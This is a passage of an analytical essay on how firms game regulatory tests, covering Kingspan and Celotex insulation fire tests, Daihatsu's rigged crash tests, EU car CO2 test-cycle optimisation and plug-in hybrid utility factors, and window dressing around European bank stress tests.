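The certifiers depended on the manufacturers as customers, which clearly had some effect but doesn't explain all of this. LABC saw its scheme partly as a way to win long-term business. In late 2014 one of its staff worried that a delayed certificate would lose it Kingspan's business, and he came to believe that the company was hinting at a larger order to get the wording it wanted. But the Inquiry described the failings of the BBA and LABC as serious incompetence and did not accuse them of joining in the deception. A certifier with no financial interest could also have made Jones's mistake.

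Some checks did work. Wintech, a firm of façade consultants, had questioned Kingspan's evidence since 2006. The National House Building Council, the largest private building inspector in England and Wales, had accepted K15 for years because of its certificate, but it was much more sceptical of RS5000. It suspected Celotex of over-engineering the rig with large, thick panels and minimal gaps, and in 2015 it rejected RS5000 for a tall building in Deptford. It didn't know about the hidden boards. It objected that nobody would build such a wall, which an inspector could see without uncovering any deception.

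An expert's report to the Inquiry made the boards public in 2018, a year after the fire, according to Inside Housing. By then, Celotex had found the discrepancy in an internal review and withdrawn the test. It says its current management had not known.

### Daihatsu's door linings and airbags

Daihatsu, a subsidiary of Toyota that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-impact tests, after a whistleblower came forward. Its staff had cut notches in the back of the test cars' plastic front-door linings so that they would break without leaving a sharp edge. The cars on sale had no notches. The affected models, made for overseas markets, included versions of the Toyota Yaris and Agya.

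A different kind of substitution emerged a month later. Two hybrid models, the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize, had to undergo a test in which a pole strikes each side of the car. Daihatsu tested the left side in front of an official witness. It was supposed to test the right side itself and submit the result, but it had neither the time nor a spare car, so it submitted figures from an in-house test of the left side as if they came from the right.

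Daihatsu appointed a committee of outside experts, which surveyed nearly 3,700 employees and published its findings that December. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), the committee found 174 further irregularities across 25 categories of test. These brought the total affected to 64 models and three engines. The earliest case dated from 1989, Fortune (2023) reported, and cases became more frequent from 2014. Some of the false reports concerned headrest impacts and test speeds, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. Daihatsu halted shipments of all its models.

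Toyota reported that some airbag tests used a different control unit from the one in the production car. The control unit decides whether a crash is happening and when to inflate the bag, so a test with a different unit may not show how the production car would behave. Engineers can also bypass the unit with a timer that fires the airbag at a preset moment after impact. Toyota later disclosed that it had submitted data from timer tests when it partly redesigned two of its own models, the Crown and the Isis, in 2014 and 2015. A timer test shows how well the airbag protects a dummy if it inflates at the right moment, but not whether the car's own sensors would trigger it at that moment.

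AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* reported that the committee partly blamed "an excessively tight and rigid development schedule". Every crash test destroys a car, so staff were under intense pressure to pass at the first attempt to keep costs down. The employees who notched the door linings feared that a failed test would delay development and sales. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, said that Toyota was not responsible and that Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had set for itself.

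Volkswagen cheated because its engine could not satisfy both the standard and its customers. At Daihatsu, at least some of those involved seem to have thought the cars would pass anyway. Whoever filled in the report for the hybrids believed there was no safety problem. A firm can therefore have a motive to game a test even when its product is good, if an honest test would make it miss a deadline.

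### Whether the product was dangerous

Emails and notched door linings can prove that a firm falsified a test, but proving that the car is dangerous takes a properly conducted test of one from the production line. According to AFP, technical checks of Daihatsu's cars were already under way when the committee reported. If a car passes with an uncut lining, its owners were as safe as the standard requires, even though Daihatsu obtained its approval by fraud. In December 2023 the companies knew of no accidents caused by the falsification, but this is only mildly reassuring because serious side impacts in any one model are rare.

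The insulation makers rely on this distinction in their defence. Celotex says that a wall containing RS5000 met the criteria in a new BS 8414 test in April 2018. Kingspan (2020) admitted shortcomings in three of its tests and apologised, but said that later tests had supported its original claims. Kingspan (2021) cited 14 successful tests and argued that the type of insulation made no material difference to the Grenfell fire. According to Inside Housing, lawyers for the survivors acknowledged that the 2005 test had since been successfully replicated. When the Inquiry published its findings in 2024, Kingspan again admitted "wholly unacceptable historical failings", according to Shares.

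The re-tests are evidence that some walls containing these foams can pass, but they only weakly support the companies' claim to customers that the foams were suitable for tall buildings in general. Walls with the new K15 failed all four tests in 2007 and 2008, and the successful repeat of the 2005 test shows only that K15 can pass behind the right boards. Whether insulation is safe depends on the wall it is used in, which makes it much harder to test than a car, which the regulator tests in the form in which it is sold.

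Even an honest pass doesn't prove that a wall is safe on a real building. The BS 8414 rig has no windows or balconies, and Inside Housing notes that a wall can pass even if temperatures go well above 600 °C after the first 15 minutes. *Development of a Fire Safety Assessment Test for External Cladding Systems*, a thesis that compiled a database of these tests, found that some used constructions that do not occur in real buildings, so unrealistic rigs also appear where no deceit has been proven. According to the Fire Protection Association's *What is a BS 8414 cladding test?*, the Inquiry could not clearly link the pass criteria to the requirements of the building regulations and recommended a new test method.

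A regulator that discovers a false test has good reason to suspend the approval at once, before anyone knows whether the product is dangerous, because it has lost the evidence it based the approval on. Recalling cars or stripping insulation from occupied buildings is a bigger step and requires evidence about the product itself. The Daihatsu employee who saw no safety problem in the hybrids may well have been correct, but the right-hand crash test was meant to check that belief.

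## Optimising for a published test cycle

Kingspan and Daihatsu had to conceal what they did to their specimens. European carmakers had much less to hide when they lowered their official CO2 values, because the test procedure allowed them a lot of flexibility. Engineers who know a test's exact speeds and preparation rules can tune a car to them without software that detects the test.

### From a driving cycle to a CO2 value

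Until 2017, cars in Europe's laboratory test followed the speeds prescribed by the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which covered about 11 km in 20 minutes with gentle acceleration and steady cruising. The WLTP replaced it in stages between 2017 and 2020. Its cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 km, with higher speeds and brisker acceleration.

A car on rollers doesn't push any air aside, so the dynamometer has to imitate the resistance of a real road. To find out how much resistance to apply, testers take the car to a track, let it coast in neutral from high speed and time how quickly it slows down. From this "coast-down" test they fit a curve:

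F(v) = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

F is the force holding the car back at speed v. The constant f₀ comes mostly from the tyres' rolling resistance, and the last term mostly from air drag. The laboratory programs the rollers with this curve, runs the cycle, collects the exhaust and divides the grams of CO2 by the kilometres driven. The result also gives the fuel consumption, because burning a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of CO2. Using the European Commission's conversion, 6.38 litres per 100 km equals 145.3 g/km.

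The official value appears on the label that buyers see, and many countries base car taxes on it. It also counts towards the average of all the new cars a maker sells in a year, which has to stay below a target. *Good on Paper*, by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026), puts the current EU-wide target at 93.6 g/km for 2025 to 2029 and the fine at €95 for every gram over the target on every car sold. A maker that sells a million cars and misses its target by 5 grams owes €475 million.

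### What the old procedure allowed

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) lists techniques described in press and industry accounts. For the coast-down test, makers took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres. They also removed optional equipment to save weight. Tape and hard tyres lower the resistance curve, which the laboratory uses for the whole cycle, so a little preparation at the track reduces the CO2 reading at almost every moment of the test.

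Carmakers had further opportunities in the laboratory. The NEDC rules allowed any room temperature from 20 to 30 °C, and an engine that starts warmer has less friction. The car could start with a full battery, so the engine did not have to recharge it during the test. The authority accepted the maker's declared CO2 value as long as the measured value was no more than 4% higher. Engineers could also calibrate the engine to be most efficient at the cycle's speeds and accelerations.

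Most of this was probably legal. According to Reynaert and Sallee, European rules did not expressly prohibit makers from submitting modified test cars, whereas American law was much more explicit about the car and the procedure. A car with taped seams was specially prepared for the test, as Kingspan's trial foam was. But Kingspan's foam went into a report under the name of a product on sale, while the carmakers were using a gap in the rules, and the test houses, which the makers paid, knew about it. Calibrating an engine to the cycle is even further from fraud, because the car behaves the same way on the road whenever someone drives it as it is driven in the test.

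### The gap grew once the number mattered

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's CO2 value. In 2007 the EU announced a CO2 standard, which it passed into law in 2009 and began to enforce in 2012. If makers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to CO2.

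Reynaert and Sallee measured on-road fuel use with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, who made 66 million visits to filling stations between 2004 and 2015. The card recorded the fuel, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. The gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then rose sharply, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models, and the pattern was similar for every carmaker. They calculate that about 65% of the improvement in laboratory fuel economy since the new policies was false.

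Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they had little reason to drive gently. The 50% figure is therefore probably too high for Europe as a whole. But their driving habits do not explain the rise, because the drivers before 2007 were the same kind of people.

A second record comes from Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers log their fuel use. It is the source of the rise from 4% to about 37% under the old test. Díaz and colleagues use it to estimate that official average emissions of new European cars fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, while real emissions fell by 12%. In an earlier report in the same series, Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) looked only at cars with engines and left out plug-in hybrids. Official emissions of these cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, and real emissions fell by 5.8%. The three estimates cover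 different cars and years, but in each of them more than half of the official improvement did not occur in real driving.

### Who gained

Reynaert and Sallee argue that whether buyers lose when a carmaker exaggerates its cars' fuel economy depends on why the carmaker does it.

Without regulation, gaming hurts buyers in two ways. Some choose a car they would have rejected if they had known its real fuel consumption, an effect the economists call choice distortion. The maker can also charge more, because the car looks better than it is.

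A binding standard reverses the effect on price. In the simulations, makers that comply honestly have to shift their sales towards efficient models that many buyers like less, which leaves buyers much worse off. Gaming lets makers meet the standard more cheaply, and competition leads them to pass part of the saving on to buyers. This gain was about ten times as large as the harm from mistaken choices across a wide range of assumptions, so buyers were better off even when the official figures completely misled them. The journal version (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) reaches the same conclusion.

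The calculation leaves out climate damage, and the economists do not claim that gaming is good for society. At $40 per ton of carbon, they value the difference between apparent and real emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year for Europe from 2010 to 2014. Governments with CO2-based taxes also lost revenue. The costs therefore fell mainly on people other than the buyer and seller, and buyers who had paid less for their cars had little reason to complain.

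Honest carmakers also lose. In the simulations, a standard roughly tripled the gain to a single firm from gaming the test when all its rivals were honest. A regulation that depends on an easily gamed test can therefore pressure firms into gaming it when they would otherwise have reported honest figures.

### The new test and two sets of data

The WLTP closed many of the old loopholes. For cars registered in 2018, some of which had values under both procedures, the drivers' reports show a gap of 30% against the NEDC value and about 8% against the WLTP value, so the change of test narrowed the gap by about 22 percentage points.

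The on-board meters that became compulsory in 2021 record a car's total fuel consumption and distance, and makers read them remotely or when the car comes in for service. Díaz and colleagues removed incomplete, implausible and duplicate records from a set of 12.5 million, which left 7.8 million cars. For cars other than plug-in hybrids, the gap in the meter data was 18% for 2021 registrations and 19% for 2023. The gap in drivers' reports was only 11% to 12% over the same years.

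The researchers say the reasons for the difference are unclear, but they think ownership is probably a key factor. Spritmonitor's users mostly own their cars, and people who log every tank may well be unusually interested in saving fuel. Companies register about 60% of new cars in Europe, and earlier research estimated that the gap was about 8 points higher for company cars than for private ones. A fleet with that mix should then have an average gap about 5 points higher than an all-private fleet (0.6 × 8 = 4.8), which would account for most of the difference.

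Joining the two series would be misleading. If drivers' reports were used up to 2020 and meters from 2021, the gap would appear to jump by several points in a year, mainly because the sample would contain different people's cars. Even within the drivers' series, the results depend on method. Dornoff and colleagues put the gap for 2022 cars at 14%. The later report puts it a few points lower, after changes that included a different conversion from litres to grams.

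This problem affects the estimate that real emissions fell by 15% between 2018 and 2023, while official emissions fell by 28%. For cars with engines, the estimated real fall was only 1%, against an official fall of 16%. Díaz and colleagues estimated real emissions for 2018 largely from the drivers' reports and for 2023 from the meters. If the drivers' reports were also too low for the whole fleet in 2018, real emissions that year were perhaps 5% higher than estimated. The real fall would then be nearer 20% for all cars and about 5% for those with engines. That would still be much less than the official fall for cars with engines, but the data aren't precise enough to support a figure of "about 1%".

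### Starting values that were too high

For a few years, carmakers had a reason to make their results on the new test, the WLTP, look worse. The EU set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a baseline drawn from early WLTP values. Suppose a maker's cars measure 120 g/km but it declares 125.4, which is 4.5% more. A 15% cut then leaves it with a target of 106.6 g/km instead of 102. High WLTP values did the maker little harm in the meantime, because until 2020 the EU judged compliance on the old NEDC scale.

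In July 2018 the European Commission said its researchers had found signs of this. In early WLTP results, declared values were on average about 4.5% above measured ones, and in some cases 13%. Some cars had started the test with a depleted battery, or had run it with the system that stops the engine at red lights switched off. Both raise measured emissions, whereas the older techniques lowered them. A maker might honestly declare a slightly high value so that later checks on production cars do not exceed it, but that would not explain a depleted battery. The EU then based its starting point on measured values instead of declared ones, which removed the reward for over-declaring.

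Inflated declared values would also have made the early gap look too small. In drivers' reports, the gap was 8% for 2018 and 12% for 2023. If the 4.5% inflation applied to all cars registered in 2018, which is uncertain, that year's gap would have been about 13% against the measured values (1.08 × 1.045 ≈ 1.13). In that case, the gap for ordinary cars has not grown under the new test, and it only appeared to grow because makers stopped over-declaring.

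### How plug-in hybrids get such low values

A plug-in hybrid can run mainly on its battery until the charge is low, and then mainly on its engine. The laboratory measures both modes, and the official value is an average of the two:

official CO2 = U × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO2 in engine mode)

The utility factor, U, is the assumed share of driving done on electricity. LeRaffl gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g/km on petrol. Its official emissions value is 40 g/km if U is 75% and 120 g/km if U is 25%, although the car and both laboratory measurements are the same.

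Regulators take U from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E, 2022), they based the curve on data from conventional cars because they had too little on plug-in hybrids. Such data can show how many trips are short enough for a battery, but not how often people will plug in.

The gap for 2023 registrations averaged 401% but varied widely between makers. Díaz and colleagues found the largest gap, 614%, at Mercedes. Mercedes made more than 90% of that year's diesel plug-in hybrids, which had an average gap of 736%.

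In September 2026, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* added figures for cars registered in 2024, from the meters of 220,000 plug-in hybrids. Their official emissions averaged 24 g/km and their real emissions 145 g/km, compared with 28 and 138 g/km for 2023. T&E calculates that the gap grew from 386% to 500%. Its 2023 figures differ slightly from those of Díaz and colleagues, who weighted the cars by registrations.

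Most of that increase comes from the fall in the official value. If that value had stayed at 28 g/km while real emissions rose to 145, the gap would have been about 420%. Official values fell at least partly because batteries grew. The average electric range rose by about 10 km in 2024, to 78.4 km, and a longer range means a higher U whether or not anyone uses it. The newest cars in the meter data may not be typical, since makers can read expensive models remotely before the others come in for service. Still, these averages show no sign that the bigger batteries reduced emissions on the road.

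Plug-in hybrids' real CO2 saving over conventional cars is modest. T&E puts it at 14% for 2024, measured against 169 g/km for conventional cars. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), from the Commission's research centre, estimates that petrol plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 emit 131 g/km, 21% less than the 166 g/km for ordinary petrol cars.

According to the European Commission, petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 had average official CO2 emissions of 137.7 g/km, compared with 37.7 g/km for plug-in hybrids. Plug-in hybrids were about a tenth of the cars with engines registered that year, so they lowered the official average for that group by about 10 g/km. That average fell by 23 g/km in total between 2018, when plug-in hybrids were still rare, and 2023.

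### The dispute over the correction

In 2023 the EU decided to lower the utility factors in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. All the meter data published so far are from cars registered before 2025, so the "six times" figure does not reflect the first step. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT's European office, says even the 2025 correction does not make the estimates accurate (newmobility.news, *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions*, 2026).

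Carmakers want to stop at the first step. In March 2026, the presidents of the carmakers' association ACEA and the suppliers' association CLEPA wrote to the president of the Commission, in a letter headed *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). Ola Källenius, who also runs Mercedes-Benz, signed it for ACEA. The letter makes several arguments:

- Newer models have longer electric ranges and charge faster, so their share of electric driving should rise.
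- Electric driving ranges from around 15% of distance in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, and is higher where charging is cheap and easy to find. Governments should improve charging instead of penalising the technology.
- Plug-in hybrids support jobs and suppliers in an industry that is already losing both.
- The correction would push most current and future plug-in hybrids over 50 g/km, the limit for counting as a low-emission vehicle, and they would lose incentives.

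The letter does not claim that the official values are accurate. Its points about jobs and charging may justify subsidising plug-in hybrids, but they do not justify understating their emissions. The argument about range is a forecast that the 2024 data do not support so far. The last point implies that most of these cars qualify as low-emission vehicles only because of the assumption.

On 28 November 2026, the day before the second step was due to start, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the postponement would apply retroactively from 29 November, and that member states or the European Parliament can still object. According to LeRaffl, a committee of member states is due to vote on 8 December.

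The Commission says the freeze gives carmakers time to invest and encourages longer electric ranges, since cars with a range below 80 km do not benefit. It says it will update the factors regularly from real driving data after 2030. But the average new plug-in hybrid was already within 2 km of the threshold in 2024 and ranges were rising fast, so the freeze probably covers most new models. The curve also assumes the most electric driving for these longer-range cars, and an error in that assumption matters most for them.

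Britain has gone further in the makers' favour. From April 2026 they may publish CO2 figures on the pre-2025 basis for two years, according to Autocar's *UK PHEVs set to avoid Europe-wide CO2 rises*. Some models will therefore have a lower official figure in Britain than identical cars elsewhere in Europe. Company car tax in Britain is also lower for cars at or below 50 g/km, so employers and drivers benefit from a low figure, as the makers do.

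### How much of the gap is gaming

Carmakers and their critics agree that driving habits affect fuel consumption. Company and private cars take the same test, but the gap between tested and real-world consumption differs by about 8 percentage points between the two groups, which suggests how much driving habits matter. Differences between makers are harder to interpret. From 2021 to 2023, the average gap excluding plug-in hybrids was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat, but Toyota may sell more hybrids or have customers who drive more gently.

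Driving habits could explain why a gap exists, but they can hardly explain why it grew under the old test. Drivers would have had to become steadily more wasteful from about 2007, just as the official values began to affect taxes and fines. Habits also cannot explain why 2018 cars had a gap of 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one.

ACEA also objected to the data when the ICCT published a gap of 14% based on drivers' reports. A spokesperson said that the data was "not fully representative", that only the on-board meters were an official source, and that there was too little meter data to establish a trend, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. These points were reasonable at the time. The meters now cover millions of cars and show a larger gap, so the drivers' reports were unrepresentative in a way that favoured the carmakers.

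Most of the growth from 4% to 37% under the old test was probably due to test-cycle optimisation, including the preparation of test cars. Some of it had other causes, such as air conditioning, which became common during those years but was switched off in the test. Nobody has measured how much each technique contributed, so a precise share would be a guess.

Ordinary cars show little sign of gaming under the new test. The Commission expected a gap of about 16%, and the meters recorded 19%. The extra 3 points could come from optimisation, heavier cars or the choice of sample. The expected 16% may also include some gaming, since the Commission derived it from past data on real driving rather than from a test of honestly prepared cars. But the gap has grown by only one point in two years, which looks nothing like the old pattern.

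Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap, and almost all of it can be explained without manipulation in the laboratory. Regulators assumed too high a share of electric driving, and carmakers legally and openly designed and sold cars that did well under that assumption. Carmakers are right that they can't make anyone plug in a car. But in their own letter, they put electric driving at less than half of the distance even in the best countries, and they ask the Commission to keep using a formula that assumes more.

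## Window dressing around bank stress tests

European carmakers could tune a car to its test because they knew the procedure. Large European banks know both the procedure and the starting date of their stress test. A car keeps its design after approval, but a bank can make temporary changes, known as window dressing, such as selling a bond in December and buying it back in January.

### From a balance sheet to a capital requirement

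The EU-wide stress test normally takes place every two years, under the European Banking Authority (EBA). Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj (2025) describe the procedure in *Gaming the test*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB):

1. Each bank takes its balance sheet on 31 December and calculates its CET1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The weights count most company loans at or near their full value and most government bonds at zero. A bank can therefore raise the ratio by adding capital or by moving into assets with lower weights.
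2. In late January the EBA publishes a scenario. In the severe version for 2023, the EU economy shrank by 6% over three years, unemployment rose by 6.1 percentage points, and share prices in advanced economies halved in the first year.
3. The bank uses its own models to project its losses over the three years. It has to assume that it replaces every maturing loan with a similar one.
4. It adds its projected income to its capital, subtracts the losses and works out the CET1 ratio that remains. Supervisors compare the answer with their own models and with other banks' answers, and they can make the bank revise it.
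5. The results come out in late July. The test no longer has a pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital each bank should hold. A bank that needs less capital can pay more to its shareholders.

The assumption about maturing loans makes the starting date more important, because the calculation treats the bank as owning its 31 December assets for three years.

For the 2021 and 2023 tests, the EBA published its method in the preceding November, seven or eight weeks before the starting date, so banks had time to adjust their holdings. It published the scenarios about a month after the starting date, too late for banks to fit those holdings to the exact recession in the test. But banks have a fair idea of what to expect, because they can study earlier tests and supervisors consult the industry while preparing the new one.

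Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, including €10 billion of risky corporate bonds with a risk weight of 100%. In December it sells the bonds and deposits the money at the central bank, which has a risk weight of zero. In January it buys similar bonds. Ignoring income, the bank's losses in the stress scenario equal 6% of its risk-weighted assets.

| | Before the sale | 31 December | After buying back |
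|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | €12bn | €12bn | €12bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | €100bn | €90bn | €100bn |
| CET1 ratio | 12.0% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Losses in the scenario | €6.0bn | €5.4bn | €6.0bn |
| CET1 ratio after the losses | 6.0% | 7.3% | 6.0% |

The published result would be 7.3%, but if the recession arrived in February the bank would end up at 6.0%. The deception would cost it some trading fees and a few weeks' interest.

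The ratio falls by 6 points in every column. Window dressing would therefore mislead a supervisor by 1.3 points about the level after the recession, but not about the size of the fall. To reduce the fall, the bank would have to sell assets whose losses in the scenario are unusually large for their risk weight.

### Tested and untested banks in 2021 and 2023

Cuzzola and colleagues used confidential supervisory data on 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test. They matched each bank with a similar one outside the test and compared how the two groups changed from quarter to quarter. This should cancel out anything that affects both groups, such as the adjustments banks ordinarily make at year-end.

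In the last quarter before the test, the tested banks' CET1 ratios rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points relative to those of untested banks. The ratio rose by about 2 percentage points, starting two quarters before the test, at the weakest 25% of banks, measured by how much capital they lost in the test. It did not change significantly at the strongest 25%.

The weak banks raised their capital ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets rather than by adding capital. The cut was about 5% on the main estimate and up to 10% at the top of the range. The tested banks had an average ratio of 18%, which a 5% cut would raise only to about 18.9% (18 ÷ 0.95). The reported rise of 2 points would require a cut of about 10%, so it is consistent only with the top of the range.

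The improvement soon disappeared. In both years the ratios were already falling back while the test was under way, and they fell faster in 2023 than in 2021. A bank that had decided to become safer would be unlikely to reverse that decision within a few months, so this is the paper's best evidence that the banks raised their ratios temporarily for the test's reference date.

The banks that did the most window dressing also scored the worst. This could happen because the researchers ranked banks by how far the ratio fell in the test, and as the invented example shows, a bank can raise its starting ratio without reducing the fall. Weak banks also had good reason to expect a poor result, since nine of the 23 banks in the worst quarter in 2018 were there again in 2021. Banks that had done badly in the previous test also raised their ratios before the next one, by up to 2 points.

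The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If 25% of the banks gained 2 points and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by 0.5 points, more than the estimated 0.2. The two estimates start from different quarters, which may partly explain the difference. The method also assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the test, and the average effect only narrowly passed the statistical check of that assumption (p = 0.08).

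The matched banks were also much smaller. A typical tested bank had about 20 times the assets of its match, because the test covers the largest banks and leaves few others of similar size. Very large banks have their own reasons to shrink at the end of the year. Cuzzola and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability and country, and concluded that the effect went beyond routine year-end behaviour. They cite earlier research that also found window dressing by American banks before the Federal Reserve's tests.

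Supervisors also worry that if every bank prepares for the same recession, they may all buy the same assets and then try to sell them in the same crisis. Cuzzola and colleagues scored the similarity of banks' portfolios from 0 to 1. Relative to untested banks, similarity among tested banks fell by about 1% before the test and by about 2% during and after it. Unlike the rise in the capital ratio, the fall in similarity lasted. This suggests that weak banks reduced their risk in different ways, which makes a simultaneous sale less likely.

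*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) found the opposite in the United States, where the tests led the largest banks to hold more similar portfolios. One plausible reason is that the Federal Reserve applies the same models to every bank, so they all have reason to avoid the same loans. European banks use their own models, which may keep their portfolios different but also gives them a second way to improve their results.

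### Changing the model instead of the balance sheet

A European bank can still influence its result after 31 December, because it calculates its own losses. The ECB (2019) published an article arguing that this approach may be prone to "gaming", since banks want to look resilient.

Two economists at the Federal Reserve, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), looked for evidence in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. Outsiders cannot see the banks' models, but the EBA publishes the loss rates that each bank projects, by country, type of loan and year. The economists used these figures to estimate how the losses of 50 banks depended on the scenario:

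log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = αᵢ + βᵢ × F

l is the share of its loans that bank i expects to lose in a given country and year. F combines that country's growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario into one number. The constant αᵢ is the bank's general level of losses, and βᵢ is how strongly those losses react to a bad economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated αᵢ, βᵢ and the weights in F separately for the 2014 and 2016 tests, and treated each set of estimates as that year's models.

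A bank's projected losses can change between tests because the scenario changes, because its exposures change (how much it has lent, and to whom), or because its model changes. With estimated models for both years, the economists could mix the ingredients, for example by running the 2014 models on the 2016 scenario. For the severe scenarios, the total losses came out as follows:

| | 2014 scenario and exposures | 2016 scenario and exposures |
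|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

Projected losses fell by €75 billion between the 2014 and 2016 tests, from €254 billion to €179 billion. Updating only the exposures lowers them to €237 billion. Updating the scenario as well makes almost no difference, and updating the models removes the remaining €58 billion. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected 2016 losses would have been about a third higher. The economists' summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), gives 28%, which matches the logarithmic difference between €237 billion and €179 billion.

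On the 2014 test, the 2016 models would have produced losses of €387 billion, about 50% more than the 2014 models did, so they were not simply more lenient. The effect of the models depends on which test they are applied to, so the €58 billion is not a fixed amount of manipulation. Each year's models gave the lower losses on that year's own test. Banks would produce this pattern if they fitted their models to each year's scenario.

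The figures for individual banks support the same conclusion. Changes to the model tended to lower losses the most at the banks where the new scenario would have raised them the most. Within a bank, the adjustment was stronger for countries where the bank had lent more, so that a lower loss rate would reduce its total losses more. Safer lending could justify a more lenient model, so Niepmann and Stebunovs adjusted for changes in the riskiness of each bank's loans, and the link remained. After that adjustment, the model changes were worth an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, and 15% for the ten banks that gained the most.

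Some of this could be an artefact of the method. Any error in applying the 2014 models to the 2016 scenario makes the scenario effect look larger and the model effect look more negative, which would link the two even if no bank had adjusted anything. But estimation error alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the economists found much the same link when they measured the model effect on the 2014 test, where that error does not enter both figures.

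Investors' reactions also fit the idea that banks had gamed the test. In the two days after the EBA published the 2016 results, share prices rose more for banks whose model changes had cut their losses more. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also rose more, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. If investors had believed the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Investors seem to have expected lower capital requirements, which are good for shareholders but bad for lenders.

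The same economists also gave a more favourable reading. In slides from May 2018, they reported that model changes went in the "right" direction. Banks whose 2014 models had underestimated real losses the most tended to move to models that projected higher losses. The abstract of an early draft of the paper called the changes "realistic", but the word was gone by the June version. If banks were correcting their mistakes, or supervisors were making them do so, the models should have become better at predicting real losses.

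The 2016 models were hardly more accurate than the 2014 models. They explained 50% of the variation in actual loss rates between 2013 and 2016, compared with 48% for the 2014 models, and were slightly worse at ranking the banks. Models tended to improve at banks with little spare capital, which supervisors probably watched more closely, and to get worse at stronger banks. Niepmann and Stebunovs thought the improvement was compatible with strategic adjustment and made it harder to detect.

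They also could not determine which changes the banks had made on their own and which they had negotiated with supervisors, because the EBA publishes only the final figures. This is the biggest weakness in their case, since it leaves a strong pattern that benefits the banks but no direct evidence of what any bank intended. Their preferred remedy is for supervisors to run the same models for every bank, as the Federal Reserve does, although the Federal Reserve has since decided to publish its models.

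### Selling before the date and buying back after it

German records of individual securities and loans show which assets a bank sold and whether it bought them back, which a fall in risk-weighted assets doesn't reveal. In October 2013 the ECB announced a review of the assets of the largest euro-area banks, which it was about to start supervising. *Stressed Banks?* (Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues) uses the German records to compare banks inside and outside the review. After the announcement, the reviewed banks reduced their holdings of riskier securities and their riskier lending. After the review, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier lending in the same way.

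The securities behaved like the bonds in the invented example. Loans are different because a bank that has lent to a local manufacturer can't easily sell the loan in December and buy it back in January. The same review therefore led to window dressing in the assets that banks can trade quickly and a more lasting change in their loans.

Repos are even easier to reverse. In a repo, one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon after, often the next day, so the deal works as a short-term loan with the security as collateral. A bank that lends this way can let its repos expire just before a reporting date and start lending again a few days later, without having to find a buyer for any assets.

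In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues studied confidential records of individual euro repo transactions and found that banks deliberately cut their repo activity substantially around regulatory reporting dates. They attributed this to banks' incentives to look better on those dates. The two rules that mattered most were the leverage ratio and the requirement that the world's most important banks hold extra capital, which depends partly on their size. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposures without risk weights, so even a very safe repo counts in full. If a bank has €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, letting €10 billion of repos expire raises its leverage ratio from 5% to about 5.6%.

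Both rules show how banks respond to a known date, though neither is a stress test. This behaviour also affects investment funds and other firms, which use repos to borrow cash or to place it safely overnight and still need to do so on 31 December. Bassi and colleagues concluded that regulators should act to limit the practice.

### How much of it was real strengthening

A bank that sells risky assets before a test is safer for as long as it stays out of them. If it stays out for good, the test has served its purpose, and it hardly matters that the test prompted the sale. The best way to distinguish strengthening from window dressing is therefore to check again later. By that standard, the rise in European banks' CET1 ratios and the German securities sales were mostly window dressing, while the cut in risky German lending looks more like a real change.

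Tests can also make banks safer in other ways. Cuzzola and colleagues cite research in which banks took less risk after supervisors examined their stress-test calculations more intensively. A supervisor who challenges a bank's figures for months learns about its weaknesses, even if the bank tidied up its balance sheet beforehand. The weak banks in the ECB study still ranked at the bottom of the test.

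Banks do not take every opportunity to game a test. García found that banks did not manipulate their size to avoid being tested, although many tests apply only above a certain size. This is consistent with the other evidence, because a growing bank would have to turn away business year after year to stay below a size limit, whereas window dressing for 31 December costs it a few weeks' income. García's result is a reason to doubt that banks will do whatever it takes to escape a test, but it has little bearing on whether they make cheap, temporary adjustments.

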